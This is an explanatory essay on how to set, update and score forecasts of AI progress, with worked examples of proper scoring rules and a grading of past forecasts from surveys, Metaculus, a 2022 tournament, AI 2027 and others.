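An easy milestone is useful mainly as a warning if AI misses it, and a hard one mainly as confirmation if AI passes it. Before the result comes in, a forecaster should write down how likely a pass would be if the forecast is right and how likely if it is wrong. Otherwise, an optimist may later call a pass decisive, and a sceptic may claim that everybody expected it.

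A milestone is also more informative if it uses the same kinds of task and the same standard of success as the belief it tests. AI might pass a test of short text tasks through progress that doesn't help with longer projects, which raises the chance of a pass when the belief is false. A lenient judge has the same effect by passing AI whether or not it can do the work.

Passing several milestones may add less evidence than it seems to. Two passes of the medium kind would raise the belief from 30% to 63% if the results were independent. But a single new model often sets the top score on several tests at once. If AI that passes the first milestone nearly always passes the second, the belief stays near the 46% it reached after the first pass.

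The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study with a real forecast of this type, which asked whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record, put the chance at 8%, and AI forecasting experts put it at 20%. In scenarios where AI does month-long research projects better than human researchers, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%. If this figure comes from the superforecasters, as seems likely, their estimates imply that this research milestone is about two and a half times as probable with the speed-up as without it.

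Readers can also check whether the two figures are consistent. The 8% must be an average of the estimates with and without the milestone, weighted by the probability of each case. Forecasters could not consistently give the milestone more than a 44% chance, because the cases with it would then contribute more than 8% on their own. If they gave it 25%, missing it should lower their estimate to just under 5%. The published figures are group medians, so they need to fit only roughly.

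### A report with its data removed

In November 2026, one report changed several prominent forecasts within days. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this very unexpected. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that a company would have a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After the report, all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

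How much the report should change a reader's belief depends on how likely METR would have been to publish the same estimate if progress were slower. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that progress is very fast, and that such a report would have a 60% chance of appearing if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. The report should raise her belief in very fast progress to 56%. If she also thinks there is a 50% chance that the redacted evidence is too weak to distinguish the two cases, and that the report would then have a 40% chance of appearing in either case, her belief should rise only to 42%.

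The estimate is also wide, as METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Two years of progress at the old pace would take about 18 months at the low end and 8 at the high end. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, says the move toward earlier dates is in the right direction but warns that some people are overreacting. It also argues that many forecasters should have moved months before, since the AI companies had already been describing faster work inside their laboratories. A forecaster who had taken those statements into account should move less in response to the report, because she already knew part of it.

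A forecaster can also be tested before the final date by checking whether her revisions are predictable. A good forecaster's should not be, because if she expects the next piece of evidence to bring her dates forward, she should bring them forward now. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which respondents give AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task has moved earlier three times in a row, by 1, 13 and 5 years. This is only weak evidence of a bias toward late dates, since three fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. Within a few years, a forecaster who publishes a revision every quarter will have a record long enough to judge.

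## Scoring a forecast after its date

Suppose one forecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would do half of a task pool by the end of 2026, another gave 40%, and AI did it. The first forecast was closer, but neither was simply right or wrong, because both allowed for either result. A scoring rule turns each probability and the outcome into a number, so anyone can compare the two forecasters over many milestones.

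### Yes-or-no milestones

The Brier score dates from 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe it as the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. The formula is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both.

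| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The two scores differ most for forecasts close to certainty. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by only 0.009 if the event happens but worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which later forecasts can't offset. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

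The ranking of two forecasters can depend on which score is used. Suppose nine of ten milestones happen. One forecaster gave 99% to all ten, and the other gave 70% to all ten. The first has the better Brier score (0.098 against 0.130), but the second has the better logarithmic score (0.44 against 0.47), because the logarithmic score penalizes the one miss at 99% so heavily. People who compare forecasters should therefore state which score they will use before the results come in.

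Both are proper scoring rules. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, she expects a Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p equals q, so she does best by stating what she believes. The same holds for the logarithmic score. Some natural-looking rules don't have this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the actual outcome, with higher scores better. For the question of whether a fair die will land on six, an honest 17% earns 0.72 on average, but a dishonest 5% earns 0.80.

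### Shares and dates

A forecast of a share or a date is a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades it by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or less, and the second term is 1 if the result y was x or less and 0 otherwise.

Four thresholds give a rough version. The two forecasters who gave the same probability for "at least 50% of the tasks" but disagreed about every other threshold would get these Brier scores if AI turned out to do 40% of the tasks:

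| AI can do at least | First forecast | Score | Second forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 0.003 | 60% | 0.160 |
| 25% | 80% | 0.040 | 52% | 0.230 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.203 | 45% | 0.203 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.003 | 35% | 0.123 |
| Average | | 0.062 | | 0.179 |

On the 50% question alone they tie, but over all four thresholds the first forecaster is clearly better.

For a date forecast, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is measured in years. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of being reached by the end of 2027, 50% by 2028, 80% by 2029 and 100% by 2030, and AI reaches it in 2029. Adding up the squared error for each year gives a score of 0.20² + 0.50² + (0.80 − 1)² + (1 − 1)², or 0.33 years. If a forecaster names a single year, the score is the number of years they were off, so a forecast of 2028 scores 1 year.

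### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. In this invented example, five of ten milestones happen:

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | What happened | Brier score |
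|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| B | 60% for five, 40% for five | All of the first five, none of the others | 0.16 |
| C | 80% for five, 20% for five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.16 |

A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the milestones that were met from those that weren't. B separates the two groups perfectly but is far too cautious. C is calibrated and discriminates fairly well. B and C have the same score, but B's forecasts may be more useful to an employer who wants to know which tasks to automate first, since only the order matters for that. An employer weighing the cost of a new system against the chance that it works needs C's probabilities.

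*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* suggests checking for overconfidence by comparing a forecaster's actual score with the score her own probabilities imply. A forecaster who gives each of ten milestones a 90% chance should expect a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If only seven happen, her score is 0.25. This comparison accounts for the difficulty of the questions, because easy questions lower both scores.

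Forecasts that give whole distributions can be checked by looking at where each result fell within its distribution. Open Philanthropy, a funder that commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, used this method to look for bias. If a forecaster is calibrated, about half the results should lie above her medians and about a tenth above her 90th percentiles. If 15 of 20 measured shares lie above her medians, she has probably underestimated AI, since a calibrated forecaster would get 15 or more by chance only about one time in 50.

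### A score needs a baseline

A forecaster's Brier score is informative only when compared with the score of a simple method on the same questions. She could get 0.04, close to the perfect score of 0, by giving a 20% chance to events that nobody expected, such as AI doing every job by next month.

Three baselines suit automation milestones: no change, a continuation of the trend, and the median of a crowd's forecasts. Suppose somebody forecast in mid-2026 that the best score on the Remote Labor Index would be 35% in December, and it turns out to be 30%, so she is off by 5 points. She beats the no-change baseline of 15.8%, which is off by 14. Among the trend baselines, she beats the logistic curve (45%, off by 15) and the exponential curve (63%, off by 33), but loses to the linear one (26%, off by 4). Because the result depends on the curve, somebody has to choose it in advance. The crowd's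 median is usually the hardest baseline to beat, because individual errors partly cancel out. Metaculus hides it at the start of many tournament questions to stop people from copying it.

Metaculus also compares forecasts with a chance baseline of 50% on yes-or-no questions. This baseline is too easy to beat for many milestones, because 50% is a poor forecast for anything clearly unlikely to happen by the deadline.

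Subtracting the baseline's score from the forecaster's is the safest way to compare them. Many people instead report the percentage improvement over the baseline, called a skill score, which *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, lists among the rules that are not proper. Suppose the baseline is 90% and a forecaster believes 80%. A scorer who calculates the percentage separately for each question divides her Brier score by 0.01 if the event happens and by 0.81 if it doesn't. Her errors then count 81 times as much when the event happens, so she can expect the best score by stating more than 99% rather than the 80% she believes.

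### How many outcomes it takes

A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Suppose the true chance is 70% for every milestone in a set, and the milestones are independent. One forecaster states 70% and another 60%. The second forecaster's Brier score minus the first's is

- 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 for each milestone that happens
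- 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13 for each one that doesn't

The average difference is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.01 in favor of the better forecaster. The two possible values are 0.20 apart, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.20², or 0.0084, and the standard error over n milestones is √(0.0084 / n). For the advantage of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

n = 4 × 0.0084 / 0.01² = 336

Even with 336 milestones, the better forecaster's lead would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Roughly 680 milestones would be needed for it to do so 80% of the time.

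Showing directly that a frequency of 70% doesn't fit a stated 60% takes 4 × 0.21 / 0.10², or 84 milestones. Comparing the two forecasters' scores takes four times as many, because the forecaster who states 70% scores better as soon as more than 65% of the milestones happen, and 65% is only half as far from the true 70% as 60% is. Larger differences between forecasts take far fewer milestones to detect. If the second forecaster had stated 40%, comparing scores would take about 37.

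Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates tournaments between a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, and forecasters with random errors. With 100 questions, even a fairly large gap in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of the tournaments.

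Hardly anyone has published hundreds of forecasts about task automation. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about current events and resolve them a few months later. That is plenty to test general forecasting skill, but most of the questions were about policy, markets and diplomacy, and someone who forecasts those well might still misjudge AI. The agents' resolutions were also wrong about 5% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, such errors matter little for a 70% forecast but a great deal for a 99% one.

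### Milestones that move together

The calculation assumes that milestones are independent, but one new model often passes several at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between AI models' scores on different benchmarks. This figure is partly inflated because the data include both old and new models, and a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single general component accounts for about half the variation in scores.

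The correction for related tasks in a sample also applies to milestones. It divides their number, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ. If ρ is 0.5, which is again only a guess, ten milestones provide as much information as about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, since 336 milestones with this correlation provide as much as just under two.

Suppose an optimist gave each of ten milestones a 90% chance, a sceptic gave each a 50% chance, and AI passed all ten. If the milestones were independent, this result would be 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely under the optimist's forecast as under the sceptic's. But if one new model passed all ten in the same week, and a slightly weaker model would have failed them all, the result would be only 1.8 times as likely, the same as for a single milestone.

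A scorer can reduce the problem by grouping milestones that depend on the same ability and counting each group once. Milestones several years apart, or in very different kinds of work, add more evidence than ten benchmarks from the same month. Metaculus lowers the weight of closely related questions in its tournaments. The scorer should choose the groups in advance, because afterwards an optimist could easily justify counting ten hits separately and ten misses as one.

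### Dates that have not arrived

A forecast that AI will reach a milestone in 2030 can get a partial score in 2026, as long as it includes a probability for "by now". These two invented forecasts date from the end of 2023:

| Milestone reached by the end of | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2% | 10% |
| 2025 | 6% | 25% |
| 2026 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 50% | 75% |

If AI hasn't reached the milestone by the end of 2026, the forecasts of 12% and 40% for that date have Brier scores of 0.12² = 0.014 and 0.40² = 0.16. If it has, their scores are 0.88² = 0.77 and 0.60² = 0.36.

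Using every year that has passed gives a fuller score. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that the CRPS remains proper if the sum stops at the present date. In the example, the first forecaster scores 0.02² + 0.06² + 0.12² = 0.018 years, and the second scores 0.23 years. The logarithmic score for a milestone still open is −ln(1 − F), where F is the forecast probability that the milestone would be reached by now. The first forecaster scores 0.13 and the second 0.51.

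These scores cover only the years so far, so the first forecaster's 2026 score would be the same if she had given 13% for 2030 instead of 50%. The ranking can also change later. In a simulation by Taggart and colleagues, a forecaster who habitually expected events too late beat a less informed but unbiased one when scoring stopped at six months, but lost when it stopped at twelve.

Sometimes a milestone can't be checked up to the present because the source has closed, as Mechanical Turk did. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) covers cases in which observation ends at different times. With the logarithmic score, the scorer uses the probability each forecaster gave that the milestone would not be reached by the last date anyone could check. This is fair only if the closure had nothing to do with the milestone, given what the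 forecasters knew. If a market closed because AI had taken over its work, scoring the milestone as "not yet reached" would favor the wrong forecaster.

Early answers cause a subtler problem on sites that average a forecaster's score over time. A question about a milestone "by the end of 2028" can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will reach the milestone at the end of 2027 and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that it will at the end of 2028. Her honest forecast during 2027 is 36%. If the site averages her scores only until the question resolves, her 2027 forecast gets full weight if the answer is yes in 2027 and half weight otherwise. She then gets the best expected score by stating 47%. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole planned period and counting scores as zero after an early answer.

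### Judging only the milestones AI passed

People mostly discuss forecasts when something striking has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if forecasts are judged only on those cases, always predicting the striking event becomes a good strategy.

Suppose AI passes six of 20 milestones. One forecaster gave every milestone a 90% chance, and another gave every one 30%. On the six that AI passed, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.49, so the first forecaster looks better, because lower scores are better. On all 20, the scores are 0.57 and 0.21, so the second forecaster did better. Articles that list only the milestones AI missed make low forecasts look more accurate than they were.

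A proper score doesn't prevent this. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products and scored forecasts of when each would fail. When they used only the products that had failed within four months, a forecaster who systematically expected failures too early scored better than one whose probabilities were exactly right (0.237 against 0.315, where lower is better). The accurate forecaster came out ahead when they included the products that were still working and cut off the CRPS at six months.

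A scorer therefore needs the full list of milestones from the time of the forecast. Lerch and colleagues also explain that scorers can safely group cases by forecast but not by outcome. For example, a scorer can fairly select all the milestones a forecaster gave at least 80%, but not all the milestones AI passed.

### Median years and vague phrases

Public forecasts often consist of one year or a phrase such as "likely by 2028". The scorer can still do something with many of them:

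1. **Ask for numbers.** If the outcome is still open, the forecaster may be willing to give probabilities for several dates.
2. **Score a median year by its error in years.** Treating it as a 50% forecast is useless, because 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Before the outcome is known, replace any later date with the present one. In 2026, a median of 2024 for a milestone still open is already off by two years. Medians of 2030 and 2060 both have an error of zero so far.
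3. **Score each stated percentile separately.** "A 10% chance by 2025" is a yes-or-no forecast, with a Brier score of 0.01 if AI missed the date and 0.81 if it didn't.
4. **Give a phrase a range of probabilities.** This has to happen before the scorer looks at the outcome. If "likely" means 60% to 90%, the Brier score is between 0.01 and 0.16 if the event happens, and between 0.36 and 0.81 if it doesn't.
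5. **Compare both ends of the range with the baseline.** Against a baseline of 50%, which scores 0.25, "likely" wins at both ends if the event happens and loses at both if it doesn't. If the two ends give different verdicts, there is no verdict.

In some cases the scorer should refuse:

- The forecast has no date, or its wording leaves the outcome open, as in the 2018 survey about the share of human tasks.
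- The forecaster wrote only that AI "could" or "might" do something, which fits any probability above zero.
- The forecast depended on a condition that didn't come about, such as "unless developers slow down" when they did slow down.
- The forecast is a mean date, and some outcomes are still open. Suppose two people in 2010 both gave a 90% chance to 2011 and the remaining 10% to a single later year, 2030 for one and 2070 for the other. Their mean dates are about 2013 and 2017. Both dates have passed, but nothing that happened before 2026 could show which forecast was better.
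- Somebody picked the forecast out of a longer list after seeing the result, and the rest of the list is missing.

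## What past forecasts of AI milestones got right and wrong

Enough forecasts of AI milestones have come due for people to start grading them. The results differ widely between groups of forecasters, and some depend on how the grader interpreted a few ambiguous questions.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In the first AI Impacts survey, machine-learning researchers estimated the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at StarCraft. One grader checked the median answers in February 2023. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, so the grader looked at what respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey, leaving that year for the work. A task counted as met only if someone had publicly done it with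 an AI system.

The grader credited the respondents with the highest of the three percentages whose date had passed, and with 10% if none had.

| Forecast | Number of tasks | Tasks AI had done |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

For many tasks in the top row, the respondents' actual estimate was between 10% and 50%. Allowing for this, the grader estimated that they had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to happen, and ten did. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. The forecasts therefore don't seem to have been much too early or too late overall.

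The score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every task the same 31% chance would have scored the same. Nobody could have known the 31% figure in advance, but the comparison suggests that the respondents were better at predicting how many tasks AI would do than which ones. The grader judged that AI had progressed faster than the respondents expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

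Readers disputed several of the rulings:

- **Sorting.** A researcher at AI Impacts objected that the question about sorting very long lists required a particular kind of neural network, but later accepted the ruling that AI had done it.
- **Python code.** The system had to write a sorting program when given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples. OpenAI's Codex had trained on public code, which included such programs. The grader thought the condition covered only what the system receives after its training.
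- **Transcription.** The standard was a typical person listening to varied accents in a noisy place. OpenAI's Whisper came close to professionals on English speech, but a reader who tried it on a noisy recording thought a typical person would do better.
- **Essays and translation.** The grader ruled that AI had done neither. One reader thought that ChatGPT could already do both.

Recalculating the score from the grader's table shows how much these rulings matter.

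| Rulings | Tasks AI had done | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, Python and transcription don't count | 7 | 0.16 |
| The grader's own | 10 | 0.21 |
| Essays and translation count as well | 12 | 0.26 |

The respondents expected AI to manage about nine tasks, so they look slightly too optimistic about AI under the strictest rulings and too pessimistic under the most generous ones. Their score is good under the strictest rulings, but under the most generous ones it is worse than if they had said 50% every time. The ruling on sorting doesn't affect the score, because the forecast for it was 50%.

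Some milestones may have been missed for lack of effort rather than because they were infeasible. The respondents rated the computer game Angry Birds as the easiest task, with a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players within six years. No AI system had publicly done so by 2023, most likely because no large laboratory had seriously tried.

The survey also produced two different forecasts for 2026, depending on how the question was asked (Grace 2017). Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median forecast had 16 of the tasks as more likely than not within ten years. Among those who named dates, it had 28. If AI can now do 22 of the tasks, the first forecast was too slow and the second too fast. The four tasks that neither method put within ten years were translating a newly found language, proving publishable theorems, doing well in the Putnam competition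 and writing a bestseller.

The 2016 respondents may have been lucky. One critic of the grading pointed out that respondents in the 2022 round still expected several milestones to take about five years, and ChatGPT met them within months.

### Metaculus and the 2022 tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer. In its review, Open Philanthropy reports an average logarithmic score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. On this version of the score, higher is better, and a forecaster who treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely would get zero.

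About 70% of the predictions scored above zero, which means they beat chance, but that share doesn't measure by how much. The comparison with the rest of the site is also rough, because the same forecast scores higher when the question allows a wider range of answers. The AI questions could have scored lower partly because their ranges were narrower. An earlier set of AI questions, with only 11 numerical answers, averaged 1.77.

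Taken together, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. AI did better on benchmarks than the forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less than expected. Economic figures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly lower than forecast, but chance could explain that. The reviewer doubted that the computing and paper questions were good measures of AI progress, because many of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines.

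A 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity gave a clearer result. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers forecasts by 169 superforecasters and subject experts on the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probabilities these forecasters assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
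|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected AI progress to be far slower than it was, the superforecasters even more so. They were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which they expected to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and which cost $7.50, so they didn't underestimate progress in every technology. The four AI results all depended on better language models, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate surprises.

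Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than assuming nothing would change or simply extending the past trend. These two methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

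### Forecasts for 2025

The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest's survey for 2025 expected much faster progress. Half of them thought AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their results.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
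| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The starting figures for RE-Bench, FrontierMath and SWE-bench include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Some people answered before the announcement, when the available figures were much lower.

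The 88% forecast for SWE-bench may have been too high because of faults in the test. Epoch AI, reviewing the survey, thought flawed problems were unlikely to explain the result, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If nobody could solve those honestly, the highest fair score was 83.6%, and better programming alone could hardly have raised it to 88%.

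The revenue forecast started from a baseline of $4.7 billion, which was too low because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so correcting the baseline would have removed only part of the error.

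Some individual forecasters also expected much faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a prediction that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, would reach 75% by the end of 2025. It reached 37.2%. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) notes that Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans in 2025, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of all code by the end of that year. Neither had happened by mid-January 2026.

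### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared actual AI progress with its own scenario. It estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, and in July 2026 it revised that estimate to about 75%.

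The 65% depends on how the authors averaged their 15 numerical predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors grouped the predictions by subject first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got 58–66%. Their reason is sensible, and the method made their own forecasts look worse, but someone defending the scenario could just as easily have chosen the 84%.

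Some of the individual grades are also debatable:

- **SWE-bench.** The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. Since the highest fair score may have been 83.6%, the test could have made the prediction look worse than it was.
- **Task length.** Progress was at 104% of the pace in the authors' forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace in a graph they had published, which contained an error.
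- **OpenAI's business.** Annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Help with AI research.** This was far behind, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start of 2025.

The last of these grades was only 17%, and one of the graders said in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the starting point had changed. An invented example shows how one such revision can change a grade fourfold. Suppose the scenario had AI raising the speed of research from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal, and the graders now believe it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Measured from the new starting point, the rise is 0.20 of the predicted 0.30, a pace of 67%, but measured from the old one it is only 0.05, a pace of 17%.

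The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be unreliable and struggle to find many users. They admitted that some of these predictions were easy because AI companies were already doing what they described. They also noted that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the authors had expected a lead of three to nine months.

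Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant. However, they also know the results when they choose how to average and how to interpret vague words, and those whose forecasts failed badly may never publish a grade. The AI Futures Project reduced the problem by publishing every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so readers can recalculate the overall pace.

### Forecasts for 2026

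The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

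The forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but the result is weaker evidence of fast progress than it looks. As a reader pointed out, GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems, so the margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way. New problem sets also keep appearing, and the year's best score across many small tests is partly luck. A good forecaster would have raised her estimate of the best score for that reason alone.

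In April and May 2026, the institute asked people to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The public's median was therefore already too low, and a little more progress would exceed the other two.

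Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025. The experts may have extended that long-run trend after progress had sped up. It is harder to understand why the median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only about 1.2 doublings, or nine months at the long-run pace, so the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply.

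Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake and noticed it quickly. On 14 January 2026, when the record was just under five hours, she predicted on Planned Obsolescence that METR's longest time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative" and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

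She was reacting to a very uncertain figure, since METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. But she also had more direct evidence, because Opus 4.6 had at least some success on 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. In May, METR measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which was already above the bottom fifth of her January range. Unless METR adds longer tasks, nobody will be able to tell whether 24 or 100 hours was the better forecast.

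Her other January predictions should be easier to grade. She listed five things that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five harder versions that it probably wouldn't, and she expected to get four in each list right. For example, she thought AI would probably be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests but not a wedding for 100. If it can do both or neither, the result shows whether she underestimated or overestimated AI.

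### Do benchmarks come early and economic effects late?

The graded forecasts only partly support the common belief that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate its effect on the world.

| Forecasts | Results on tests | Use and wider effects |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus questions, resolved by 2023 | Better than forecast | No clear error on economic figures |
| 2022 tournament | Much better | None in the published AI results |
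| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Two about right, two better, one worse | Revenue higher, public concern lower |
| Cotra's answers to the same survey | Mostly worse | Revenue higher, public concern lower |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Worse on SWE-bench | Revenue slightly higher, company value and help with research lower |

The older forecasts fit the belief about tests, as do the predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of *AI 2027*'s authors, published in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the scenario, says that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years before Kokotajlo expected, and that the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. Forecasts for 2025 often erred in the opposite direction. Cotra finished third of the 421 people in the survey, but she overestimated AI performance on nearly every benchmark and predicted revenue of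 $17 billion, little more than half the true figure.

The rows of the table also overlap. Cotra answered the same questions as the other forecasters in the survey, and three of the five rows include SWE-bench and AI company revenue for the same year. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it or how many jobs it changes. None of these gradings tested a forecast of either of these economic effects.

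A forecaster's general view of AI seems to predict the direction of the error better than the type of milestone does. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the speed of progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had overestimated it a little. By his estimate, what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. The upper end is three times as long as they expected, which is more than a little. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he marked his own numbers as too slow.

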